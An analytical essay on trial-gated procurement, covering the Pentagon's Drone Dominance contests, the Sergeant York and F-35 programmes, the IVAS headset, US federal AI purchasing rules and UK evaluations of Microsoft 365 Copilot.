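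The jamming test was apparently milder than the organisers had planned. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* had described strikes at up to 20 kilometres under continuous electronic warfare, but ExecutiveGov reports strikes from 15 kilometres, with counter-drone systems in separate lanes. One reason may be that legal permission to jam radio signals on American test ranges was slow to obtain, as Leo Burkardt, an Army officer who helped design the tests, had told companies.

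Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company that supplied some of the jammers, says its jammers suppressed the drones, according to LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in that claim and gave no success rate. Its claim and the official one could both be true if the 15-kilometre flights took place outside the jamming lanes. A buyer would need to know how many drones hit their targets while the jammers were on.

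### What the Pentagon ordered and what arrived

In June, the programme manager, Travis Metz, said that the department had ordered 30,000 drones after Gauntlet I (War Department, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*). But Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) pointed out that the programme's website showed only 20,000 that month, from ten of the 11 winners. The other winner, Napatree, which placed third, had no contract yet.

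*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the website showed 22,320 drones ordered by 25 August. The increase of 2,320 is almost certainly the missing third-place order, because it is halfway between the orders for second place (2,400) and fourth place (2,240). Eleven orders of between 1,500 and 2,500 drones couldn't add up to 30,000 without bonus orders for early delivery. Neros had earned one bonus order by then, for 2,000 drones. Even if the website left that out, the total was only 24,320, so Metz's figure of 30,000 seems to be the planned one.

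Deliveries were late as well. The contracts required half of each order within two and a half months and the rest within about five. After more than five months, the companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60% of the total on the website, and only three of the 11 had finished delivering. Some of the delivered drones, including all of Skycutter's, were still waiting for inspection.

Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on, and other manufacturers don't yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips. West and Metz had warned in February that the first order might strain these manufacturers. The order was partly meant to expose such shortages and to show component makers that demand existed, which no flight trial could have done. But the shortage also limits how much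 a buyer is protected by having 11 suppliers, since all of them may be waiting for the same motors.

The department chose its next winners before the first deliveries were complete. Perennial had taken over Napatree's third-place order, and by 25 August the website listed no deliveries from Perennial. A few weeks later, Perennial won the long-range contest and an order for 8,000 drones. Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered all 2,000 of its drones, which still awaited inspection, but won nothing in the second round. There may be an innocent explanation, because the handover could have complicated the records and Perennial had supplied other drones directly to American units. But a buyer who wants to reward reliable supply should make each larger order depend on accepted deliveries from the previous order.

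The department had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros by 1 October (Terrill 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Defense Daily's *Neros Says Gauntlet II Order For Drones And Explosive Payloads* reports that this order, including warheads, was worth over $100 million. That is more than $7,000 for each armed drone, so the price caps evidently don't cover everything a soldier needs.

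In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East during the year. Most were counter-drone systems. Only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. These drones may not have come from the Gauntlets.

The programme has also added contests for other kinds of drone. Eight suppliers took part in Gauntlet 2.5, for reusable bombers, on 13 November. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that one of them, Swarm Defense, had developed its prototype in two and a half weeks. Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge To Drone Dominance Gauntlet* reports that a contest for longer-range drones, potentially worth $500 million, will follow in March 2027,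 with a check by users in June. That check is a useful addition because a drone designed in under three weeks may need many changes before a factory can build it.

### What the contests did not test

The Gauntlets measured how well briefly trained operators could complete set missions with new drones. They also measured some production capacity, but not whether companies could supply drones in large numbers. A company that builds 120 drones in five weeks makes 24 a week, and at that rate an order for 8,000 would take more than six years. Neros is better prepared than most, since it said in 2025 that it could build 2,500 drones a month. At that pace, it could fill its new order in under six months if it could get the parts and had no other customers, but it has other customers.

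The published criteria also don't cover storage. An attack drone may spend years in a depot before anyone needs it, and a maker at Fort Irwin blamed old batteries for his drones' slow launches. The department could set aside 29 drones from each order and run the earlier 29-flight reliability trial on them a year later.

The War Department says it will field more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027. But the winning drone's main advantage in Gauntlet I was a cable rather than AI, and the rules for Gauntlet II did not require any AI. Automatic target recognition, self-navigation and control of several drones by one person could give a company an advantage in Gauntlet II, but a drone steered entirely by hand could still enter.

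Neros says its Archer AI can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected, which would help when jamming cuts the radio link. Perennial says its drones delivered "precise, autonomous engagement" under heavily contested conditions. Both are company claims, and the published results don't separate hits made with AI from hits made under manual control. Testers could measure how much the AI helps by cutting the radio link at the same distance from the target on every flight, with the AI on for half the flights and off for the rest. Officials plan to test more advanced autonomy in the third and fourth rounds, when the orders will be much larger.

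### Ordering the aircraft before choosing the software

The US Air Force has divided the decision in another way, by choosing the aircraft and their software separately. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered aircraft while companies were still competing to supply the software that would fly them on missions.

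This is concurrency, but competition reduces the risk. If each software company has a 60% chance of success, relying on one company would leave the Air Force with a 40% chance of owning jets without usable autonomy. With three companies whose chances are independent, that falls to about 6%. The real figure would be higher because all three have to work with the same sensors and aircraft, so one bad sensor could cause all three to fail.

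The arrangement also depends on who controls the interface between aircraft and software. If the Air Force owns the interface, it can replace poor software and keep the jet, much as Packard wanted to replace electronics without replacing the airframe. If the aircraft maker owns it, the software contest may have only one realistic winner. Even with a good interface, the Air Force needs an operational test of the jet with its chosen software to see how the whole system performs before it orders most of the fleet.

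### When each format suits

Repeated contests suit products that several companies can build cheaply and improve within months, such as small drones. Burkardt said that battlefield feedback changes what users need about every 45 days, so a specification fixed for years would soon be obsolete. Germany's seven-year contracts for loitering munitions address the same problem with clauses that allow technical changes, but those clauses don't let new companies enter.

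A single trial with a gate suits products that are too expensive for several companies to build on speculation, as the B-1 was, and products whose worst faults are rare. If a fault causes a crash once in 1,000 flights, there is a more than 90% chance that it won't appear in 80 flights, in which case a ranking based on those flights won't reflect it. A medical device or an uncrewed aircraft that flies over a city needs a longer trial with a fixed standard, even if that leaves no time for another contest.

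The buyer also has to be able to use several winners' products at once. Burkardt told companies that every extra model means more training, manuals and parts, which is why he wanted three to five winners per mission instead of 30. A hospital would have similar trouble with three patient-record systems. A company that uses AI to answer customers can switch much more easily. It could give each of three suppliers a tenth of its enquiries and have its own staff handle the rest, then score the answers after three months and give the best supplier a larger share in the next round.

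Contests also cost the losers money. The 49 companies at Camp Grayling brought 980 drones, worth nearly $5 million at $5,000 each, and 30 of the companies did not qualify. Companies will keep entering only while they have a fair chance of a later order. The last Gauntlet is the riskiest, because the department may buy 150,000 drones from as few as three companies with no further round planned. The War Department expects the armed services to keep buying drones from their regular budgets. If the services hold their own contests, the winners will still have to compete, but if they reorder from the same three companies, most of the losers will have no reason to keep their design teams.

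## Acting on the result, and how conditions are evaded

Once the ministry has a result, somebody has to decide whether to expand the order, repeat the trial, narrow the drone's use, send it back for redesign, or stop.

A narrow pass is much weaker evidence than a clear one. In the running example, before the trial, advisers gave the drones a 0.6 chance of working. Working drones hit half the time, and useless ones hit a quarter of the time. A hit is therefore twice as likely from a working drone as from a useless one, and a miss is two thirds as likely. Each extra hit in the 20 shots replaces a miss, so it triples the odds that the drones work.

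| Hits in 20 shots | Chance that the drones work | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Stop, or redesign if the cause is known |
| 6 | 25% | Run the second round planned for near misses |
| 7 | 50% | Run the second round planned for near misses |
| 8 | 75% | Buy another tranche, with a further gate |
| 9 | 90% | Buy a large tranche |
| 11 | 99% | Expand, if the factory is ready |

With a delay cost of 100, the full order is worth placing when the chance is above about 63%, so 8 hits are enough on average. But after exactly 8 hits, the ministry still has a one-in-four chance of losing 500. If the supplier will hold its price, ordering another tranche is safer. After 11 hits, the ministry has little left to learn from range tests and should examine the production line instead.

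### What supports each decision

Repeating a trial makes sense when the trial was flawed, for example because the testers fired too few shots or tested only in calm weather, but not when someone merely dislikes the result. Buyers of AI will often be tempted to repeat a trial for that second reason, because the supplier can nearly always offer a newer model and ask for another trial. A new model should get a new trial, but the ministry should limit the number of attempts.

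Suppose instead that the drones hit 12 times out of 15 in clear weather and missed all five shots in fog. The ministry could buy fewer drones and use them only in clear weather. If software reads adults' scans well but children's badly, a hospital could likewise use it only for adults. Choosing the use after seeing the scores is risky, because a drone can do well in one condition by chance. If testers spread 20 shots evenly over four conditions, a useless drone has a 35% chance of hitting at least three times out of five in at least one of them. A short new trial in the chosen condition guards against this.

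Before redesigning a system that failed its trial, engineers need to know why it failed. They should be able to reproduce the fault, explain it, and show that their repair removes it. If nobody knows why the drones missed their targets, the ministry has no reason to expect the next version to do better.

The ministry should stop if the drones perform no better than the weapon it already has, or if no affordable repair would fix the fault.

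### Money already spent

Officials often resist stopping a project because so much money has already gone into it. They should compare the remaining cost with what that money would buy. Earlier spending matters only if it has made the remaining work cheaper or more useful.

Suppose the ministry has bought 3,000 drones at 100,000 each and then learns that each is worth only 90,000. It has lost 30 million. Because the factory is now paid for, the supplier offers the other 2,000 at 80,000 each. Buying them gains the ministry 20 million, so it should do so, although it would have been better off never starting. If the price stays at 100,000, it should stop, regardless of the 300 million it has already spent.

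The comparison should also include cancellation fees and the cost of returning to the old weapon. These future costs grow as the order proceeds, so a ministry can make a series of individually sensible decisions that add up to a purchase it would never have approved as a whole. A cap on the forecast total cost guards against this if officials set it before the first order.

### How a gate stops working

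A trial condition can stay in the contract long after it can no longer block a purchase or deployment. Most signs of this also have innocent explanations, so an outsider needs something to check.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials lower the pass mark after the trial | The price fell, or the present weapon proved worse than they thought | The dated trial plan against the final decision |
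| Officials call a failure a lesson | It was a development test, and no order depended on it | Whether the order, the date or the design changed |
| Officials grant waivers routinely | Several urgent needs arose at once | How many requests they refused, and whether old waivers expired |
| The buyer withholds results | An enemy could exploit the details | Whether auditors and legislators saw them in confidence |
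| The buyer has already ordered too much to stop | The trial needed some production models | The share ordered against the share of testing done |

Small concessions can greatly weaken a trial. If the ministry lowers its pass mark from 8 hits to 6 after the trial, the chance that a useless drone passes rises from 10% to 38%.

Waivers can destroy the value of a trial. Suppose officials keep the pass mark at 8 but approve half of the drones that fail, good and bad alike. Waiting for the trial is then worth about 38 to the ministry, down from 116 and slightly less than the 40 it would get by committing at once without a trial.

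### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft weapon with two radar-directed cannons on a tank chassis, built to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion and wanted them in service within six and a half years of the programme's start in February 1977. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) explains that the Army hoped to save time by using proven components, leaving the contractors largely alone, and starting production before it had finished testing.

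| When | What the tests showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Both competing prototypes had numerous faults | The Army chose Ford Aerospace in May 1981 |
| November 1981 to January 1982 | Ford had not corrected all the faults | The Army ordered 50 guns in May 1982 |
| 1982 | Army testers stopped a reliability test because the prototype was unfit for it | The Army ordered 96 more guns in fiscal 1983 |
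| July–August 1984 | A short operational test was inconclusive | The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put off the third order |
| April–June 1985 | The first realistic test went badly | Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985 |

The contract gave the Army a fixed-price option for each of the first three years of production, similar to the contracts an earlier section recommended. But each option came due on a calendar date, whether or not the gun had passed any tests. The target price was about $7 million a gun in the first order and $4.6 million in the second. For the third, the Army wanted $417.5 million for 117 guns, or about $3.6 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). Army officials argued that they would lose the low price if they waited. GAO credits the fixed prices with controlling costs but concludes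 that they also pushed officials to order on schedule despite the gun's faults. A buyer can keep the fixed price without the pressure to order before the trial is finished if the option's expiry date moves back when the trial is late.

In 1985 the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked. Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures; the contract required 260. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported Ford's reply that the gun had met the Army's contractual requirements. Ford's warranty went further than most because it covered design faults, but it promised only that the gun would meet its specifications in controlled tests, so Ford would owe the Army nothing under it if the gun met them and still failed in battle.

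Congress had made a similar mistake by setting a condition that a gun could meet without protecting anyone. According to Time, it released money on condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met its contract specifications.

The operational test used a better measure. In 51 half-hour trials, testers compared the losses of friendly forces defended by the Sergeant York with the losses of forces defended by the Vulcan, the gun it was to replace. To count as effective, the Sergeant York had to cut losses by 27 to 36%. Three Army offices then evaluated the results in turn, reaching conclusions increasingly favorable to the Sergeant York.

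The Army's experimentation centre thought 51 trials were too few and gave more weight to over 1,200 separate chances to engage an aircraft. It found the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency used the trials instead, but excluded some because it judged that the aircraft in them had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun had met the criteria but admitted that the criteria had limits. On 22 August the office of the Army secretary called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the limits.

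The Pentagon told GAO that the first verdict was never meant to be final and that the later evaluators had more and better data. That may be partly true. The 1,200 engagements also weren't independent, since they came from so few trials. But evaluators who drop trials afterward can change the result, even if they act in good faith. The Army would have been more convincing if it had set the rule for excluding trials before running them.

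The Pentagon's new operational test office looked at the same data and found that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces. Helicopters could stay out of its range and still fire effectively. The gun was also available at most 64% of the time, against a required 90%. Earlier that summer, the office's director, John Krings, had called the limits on the live-fire tests "significant" and suggested that the tests did not fairly represent the Soviet threat (Los Angeles Times, 1985). If the limits made the tests too easy, they would have cast more doubt on a pass than on a failure.

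Weinberger accepted the test office's verdict, even though the Pentagon had already spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns. He said that the gun offered only marginal improvements and that stopping would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). He was right not to let the money already spent keep the program going. Even Ford seems to have gained, since the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) reported that the cancellation had reduced the company's losses.

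So the gate worked, but only in the fourth year of production. Weinberger still defended the early start, saying that the United States did not have "a luxury of time". But producing the gun before testing it had not saved the time the Army expected. When he cancelled the gun, the Army no longer expected it to be ready for service before March 1987, about three and a half years late.

GAO recommended that the Army test for major shortcomings before initial production in any similar programme. The Pentagon said existing rules and the lessons it had learned should prevent a repeat. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented because the programme had ended.

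### The F-35 fighter

The Pentagon began developing the F-35 in 2001 and started buying it in 2007, when less than 1% of the testing was complete. GAO's 2013 report *Joint Strike Fighter* compares the aircraft bought with the flight testing finished in time to inform each year's purchase.

| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought so far | Cost so far | Flight testing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 | $7.1 billion | Under 1% |
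| 2011 | 90 | $21.3 billion | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6 billion | 22% |
| 2014 (planned) | 179 | $40.1 billion | 54% |
| 2016 (planned) | 289 | $57.8 billion | 91% |

As early as 2006, GAO advised the Pentagon to put off production until flight tests showed that the aircraft performed as expected. In 2007 it suggested a limit of 24 aircraft a year. The Pentagon replied both times that the risk was acceptable. It later cut its plans, and from 2010 to 2012 it bought 30 to 32 aircraft a year, not far above GAO's limit.

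Testers kept finding faults in a design that the factory was already building. The programme office expected to spend about $900 million on repairing the aircraft in the first four contracts, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American ones. That was about 8% of the average contract cost per aircraft. The office expected to spend another $827 million on repairing aircraft in the next six contracts.

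The Pentagon's official estimate of the total was $2.57 billion in September 2012 and $1.75 billion the following May. Drew reported in FlightGlobal that it was $1.69 billion by 2015. Inside Defense later reported a rise to $1.76 billion, and Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* gives a lower figure for the first twelve production lots. The 2015 figure covers only American aircraft and allows for a deal under which Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, pays half the repair costs on some contracts.

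The repair estimates are smaller than the programme's reputation suggests. Even the highest is under 4% of the $69 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on the first 365 aircraft. Because the F-35 was late, the services also expected to spend almost $5 billion on keeping 450 older fighters flying and $3.1 billion on 41 new fighters of an older type. A longer wait might have raised these costs. The repair estimates alone therefore don't prove that the Pentagon should have waited.

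They also leave out some of the damage, because deciding not to upgrade an early aircraft lowers the repair bill but leaves the services with a less capable fighter. POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* warned of this, and recalled that Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called the overlap "acquisition malpractice".

A more serious consequence was that hardly any test result could have ended the programme, though testers could still find faults for engineers to repair. The law requires an operational test before full-rate production, but the Pentagon kept buying at what it still called a low rate. While the date of the full-rate decision was open, GAO noted that the Pentagon planned to acquire up to 152 aircraft a year. At that pace it would own about a third of its planned fleet before the decision. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March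 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had built more than 990 aircraft for all its customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). By December 2024 nineteen governments had agreed to buy the F-35, and the American services had planned their future around it.

The pattern continued with the aircraft's Block 4 upgrade, which is more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The programme plans to reduce what the upgrade will deliver. In fiscal 2025, F-35s could perform all their assigned missions only 25% of the time, down from 38% four years earlier. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of that year's drop on new jets that lacked working software. Scarce parts and corrosion also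 contributed.

In September 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of the annual American report on F-35 production and modernisation for the first time in two decades, making the programme harder for outsiders to follow. Britain, which flies the aircraft, had not seen the report either, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). Some details may deserve secrecy, but a partner paying for the aircraft needs the findings as much as the Pentagon does.

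### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that shows soldiers maps, night vision and other data. In March 2021 the US Army signed a production agreement with Microsoft worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, for as many as 120,000 headsets. Soldiers had tried prototypes, but the Army had not yet run the operational test. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the whole sum on headsets that soldiers might not want to use. The Army had not set a minimum level of user acceptance that the headset had to meet.

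The operational test followed in the middle of that year, and soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Before the test, the Army had asked Congress for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more headsets in fiscal 2023. Congress refused but allowed $40 million to develop a better model.

The Army bought roughly 10,000 headsets across the first two versions, about 8% of the maximum. In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the programme. The Army also opened a competition for a successor. The headsets whose defects worried a senior official at Fort Irwin in July 2026 appear to come from that effort.

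The $22 billion was a ceiling rather than a firm order, so the Army could change course for a small fraction of that amount. But the legislature gave the firmest refusal, after the Army had asked for more.

### What these cases can prove

The Sergeant York and the F-35 are famous because they went wrong. Weapons that entered production early and worked rarely get long reports, and a programme that waited ten years and was then quietly cancelled may also get little attention. Famous failures can show how a gate fails, but not how often, or whether waiting would have led to a better result.

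GAO's 1986 report compared the time from programme start to first service for seven large Army weapons bought conventionally and two bought under accelerated strategies.

| Weapon | Strategy | Years to first service |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple Launch Rocket System | Accelerated | 6.2 |
| Black Hawk helicopter | Accelerated | 8.4 |
| Sergeant York | Accelerated | About 10 (projected) |
| Seven others, including the M1 tank and the Patriot missile | Conventional | 8.2 to 15.7, average about 12 |

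On these figures, an early start does seem to save time. Even the Sergeant York would have arrived sooner than the average conventional weapon, though it had skipped most of an early development phase. Measured from the start of engineering development, it would have taken 9.3 years, compared with 7.7 for the conventional weapons.

The rocket system is the most useful comparison, because the Army bought it in almost the same way as the Sergeant York. It entered service in March 1983, only four months late. GAO points out that the rocket launcher was simpler, since it needed no radar and did not have to hit moving targets. The Army had also scheduled an operational test of production models before full production, which the original Sergeant York plan lacked. The rocket system still had faults when full production began, but its reliability was only 1% below the minimum.

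Nine weapons are too few to separate the effect of the strategy from the difficulty of the technology. GAO says it could not separate the two even for the Sergeant York. The sample is also skewed because GAO chose weapons that had reached the troops, so a conventional programme that the Army cancelled after ten years of careful testing could not appear in it. GAO compared only speed and did not assess whether the weapons were worth their price.

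CNA's review, described earlier, found the existing research on concurrency and costs inconclusive. A better study would list every programme that began in a given period, record how much the buyer had ordered before the first realistic test, and follow each programme into service or cancellation. Until somebody does such a study, the safest conclusion is only that an early start is less risky when the technology is simple and the buyer has left time for a test whose result can still change the order.

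### Who should judge

The test office that condemned the Sergeant York was less than two years old at the time. Congress created it in September 1983 over the Pentagon's resistance, and the director's post stayed empty for many months. The office sits outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, so its staff do not depend on the service that wants the weapon. Its director approves the plans for operational tests of major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

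GAO reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law. In November he issued a wider order to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that urgently needed weapons would reach the forces faster.

There is a case for reforming testing. GAO thinks traditional testing reacts to problems late and does little to help developers go faster. But the earlier, repeated testing it proposes requires people who know how to do it. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines in December 2025. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

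In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, the office's last two directors, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), object to the cut, which they put at 80% of the office's resources. They argue that independent tests have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that others missed. Although they want more automated testing, they say the tools are not ready to replace the people who are leaving. They also expect the cut to slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits nobody has measured. For AI, they warn that soldiers could distrust a system that works or trust one that doesn't.

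Schmidt and Guertin are defending an office they used to run, and they don't say how many flaws only its testers caught. But the Sergeant York is a clear example, since the Army's official evaluation of the same test was favourable. Their point about trust is plausible, and the Pentagon could check it by comparing how soon units start to rely on well-tested and barely tested systems.

It is too early to say how the cut has affected the weapons themselves, because faults in systems ordered since 2025 may take years to appear. The visible change so far is in policy, including Hegseth's January 2026 statement about barriers in testing. The blocked F-35 report also suggests less openness, although nothing connects it to the cut.

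An independent tester should decide whether the trial was adequate and write up the result. The minister should then decide whether to buy and give reasons. The tester doesn't need a veto, because a test can't settle whether the price is fair or how badly the army needs the weapon, and a minister may reasonably buy an imperfect drone in an emergency. Parliament's budget committee should receive the tester's unedited report before it votes. A hospital can copy this cheaply by asking a statistician from another hospital to score the trial and send the results simultaneously to the purchasing hospital's board and the managers who want the software.

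### Questions for judging whether a condition was real

- Did the buyer write down the version, the pass mark and the consequences before the trial?
- Did the trial measure what users need, or only whether the supplier had met its specification?
- How much had the buyer ordered before the first realistic test?
- Could the buyer still have stopped, with another supplier or the old system available?
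- Who wrote the verdict, who could change it, and who saw the original?
- How many requests for waivers did officials refuse?
- Has a bad result ever changed the size, date or price of an order?

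## Trials before general use in public services, health care and transport

Unlike an army, a hospital or benefits office can test an AI system without worrying about what an enemy will do in the meantime. Patients or claimants who would have gained from having the system sooner lose out during the delay, and officials can often estimate that loss from their own records. The old service usually keeps running during the trial, so officials can give some people the new system, leave others with the old one, and compare the two groups, which an army can seldom do in battle.

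### The American rules for government AI

In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in federal agencies with two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems.

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs, housing and credit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real use. It must also write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it. An official must then sign to accept the risk. Once the system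 is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. The agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

The memorandum sets no pass mark. It tells agencies to plan for withdrawing AI that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level that is.

Agencies can also lawfully skip the tests in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The chief AI officer can grant a waiver if compliance would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and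 the agency normally has to publish a summary.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test the systems on offer before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. When agencies evaluate a system later, they must use their own test data, which should resemble real data and stay hidden from the supplier. The contract must give them the access and time to do this. The memo also encourages agencies to make suppliers prove each new version before release and return to the old one if the new one falls short. The rules apply whenever an agency exercises an option after September 2025 to extend an older contract, so it can't keep renewing an untested system on the old terms.

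The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers had trouble working out when in the purchasing process to assess risks and impacts. If the assessment comes after the contract is signed, it may still keep a bad system out of use, but the agency will already have committed to buying it.

Another memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to write the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into contracts for large language models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

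### What agencies did in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the risk management requirements for their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 systems in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

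The deadline stopped some systems, but agencies could also comply by reclassifying a high-impact system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software at one laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since a records system is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. Because hardly any agency used a waiver, the reclassifications are the best place for an outsider to start when judging whether the rule works.

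In August the government's personnel office made it easier to reclassify AI that helps with hiring. It said that most such uses, including support for evaluating applicants, are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI can summarise an application without being high-impact if the official then reads the underlying record and decides independently. If the official merely approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact and the agency has to test it.

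The distinction is sensible, but the same software can fall on either side of it from one week to the next. An official with 300 applications and a target of hiring within 80 days will be tempted to trust the summaries. An agency that claims the exemption could plant mistakes in a few summaries and count how many its officials catch.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in September. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. He is right about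 the directive, but where M-25-21 applies, a waiver of its minimum practices still needs yearly renewal and normally a public summary. The new power matters most for the department's own prohibitions and for its national security systems, which M-25-21 doesn't cover.

### "Scan, pilot, scale" in Britain

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, recommends that the whole public sector commit to AI in stages. Officials would first look for AI that could help with their hardest problems, then pilot it quickly and cheaply, evaluate it and publish the results. Successful pilots would get senior support and central funding to expand, up to national level if they merit it.

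The plan applies the same stages to purchasing. A department should be able to get small sums for a pilot easily and face more controls only as the investment grows. The plan also suggests paying start-ups for each competition round they get through, which would help with the costs that the American drone contests left to the losing companies.

The stages depend more on money than on results. The plan calls for "robust evaluation" but doesn't require departments to set a pass mark before a pilot starts. In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. That figure measures activity, and it would be more useful to know how many pilots were rolled out and how many were rejected.

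### Two verdicts on Microsoft 365 Copilot

A large British pilot shows why the method of evaluation matters. From October to December 2024, twelve public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files inside Microsoft's office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve, evaluated its own 1,000 licences and found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

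| | Cross-government trial | Business department's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 of the same 20,000 |
| Evidence | 7,115 survey responses, usage data on 14,500 people, five focus groups | Usage data, diaries, interviews and observed exercises, with about 300 people consenting to data analysis |
| How it measured time | Users estimated their own daily saving | Task by task |
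| Time saved | 26 minutes a day on average | Small savings on most tasks, largest for writing |
| Drawbacks | Trouble with nuanced or complex material | Scheduling and making images took longer than without Copilot |
| Productivity | 63% of users thought theirs would fall without it | No evidence of improvement |

The 26-minute saving came from a survey in which staff picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Only 36% of licence holders answered, and they were probably the keener ones. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all licence holders went a month without using it. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average falls to about 9 minutes. The Government Digital Service itself cautions that self-reported savings need other evidence to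 show their real value.

The Department for Business and Trade measured work more directly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that evaluators watched staff do set exercises as well as reading their diaries. But around 70% of the licences went to volunteers, and the department says its evaluation had no counterfactual, meaning no comparable group working without Copilot. Such a study would have had difficulty finding a productivity gain even if there was one. Headlines such as Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* are accurate but easy to misread as saying that Copilot made no difference.

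The two conclusions are compatible because staff can finish an email sooner and spend the time they save on something no evaluator measures, or on nothing in particular.

Evidence about what staff did with the time they saved may matter more to a buyer than the size of the saving. At Microsoft's list price of about $30 a month, a licence pays for itself if it saves one hour a month for somebody whose time costs $30 an hour, which is three minutes per working day. Both 26 minutes and 9 minutes are well above that, so a more exact figure wouldn't change the decision.

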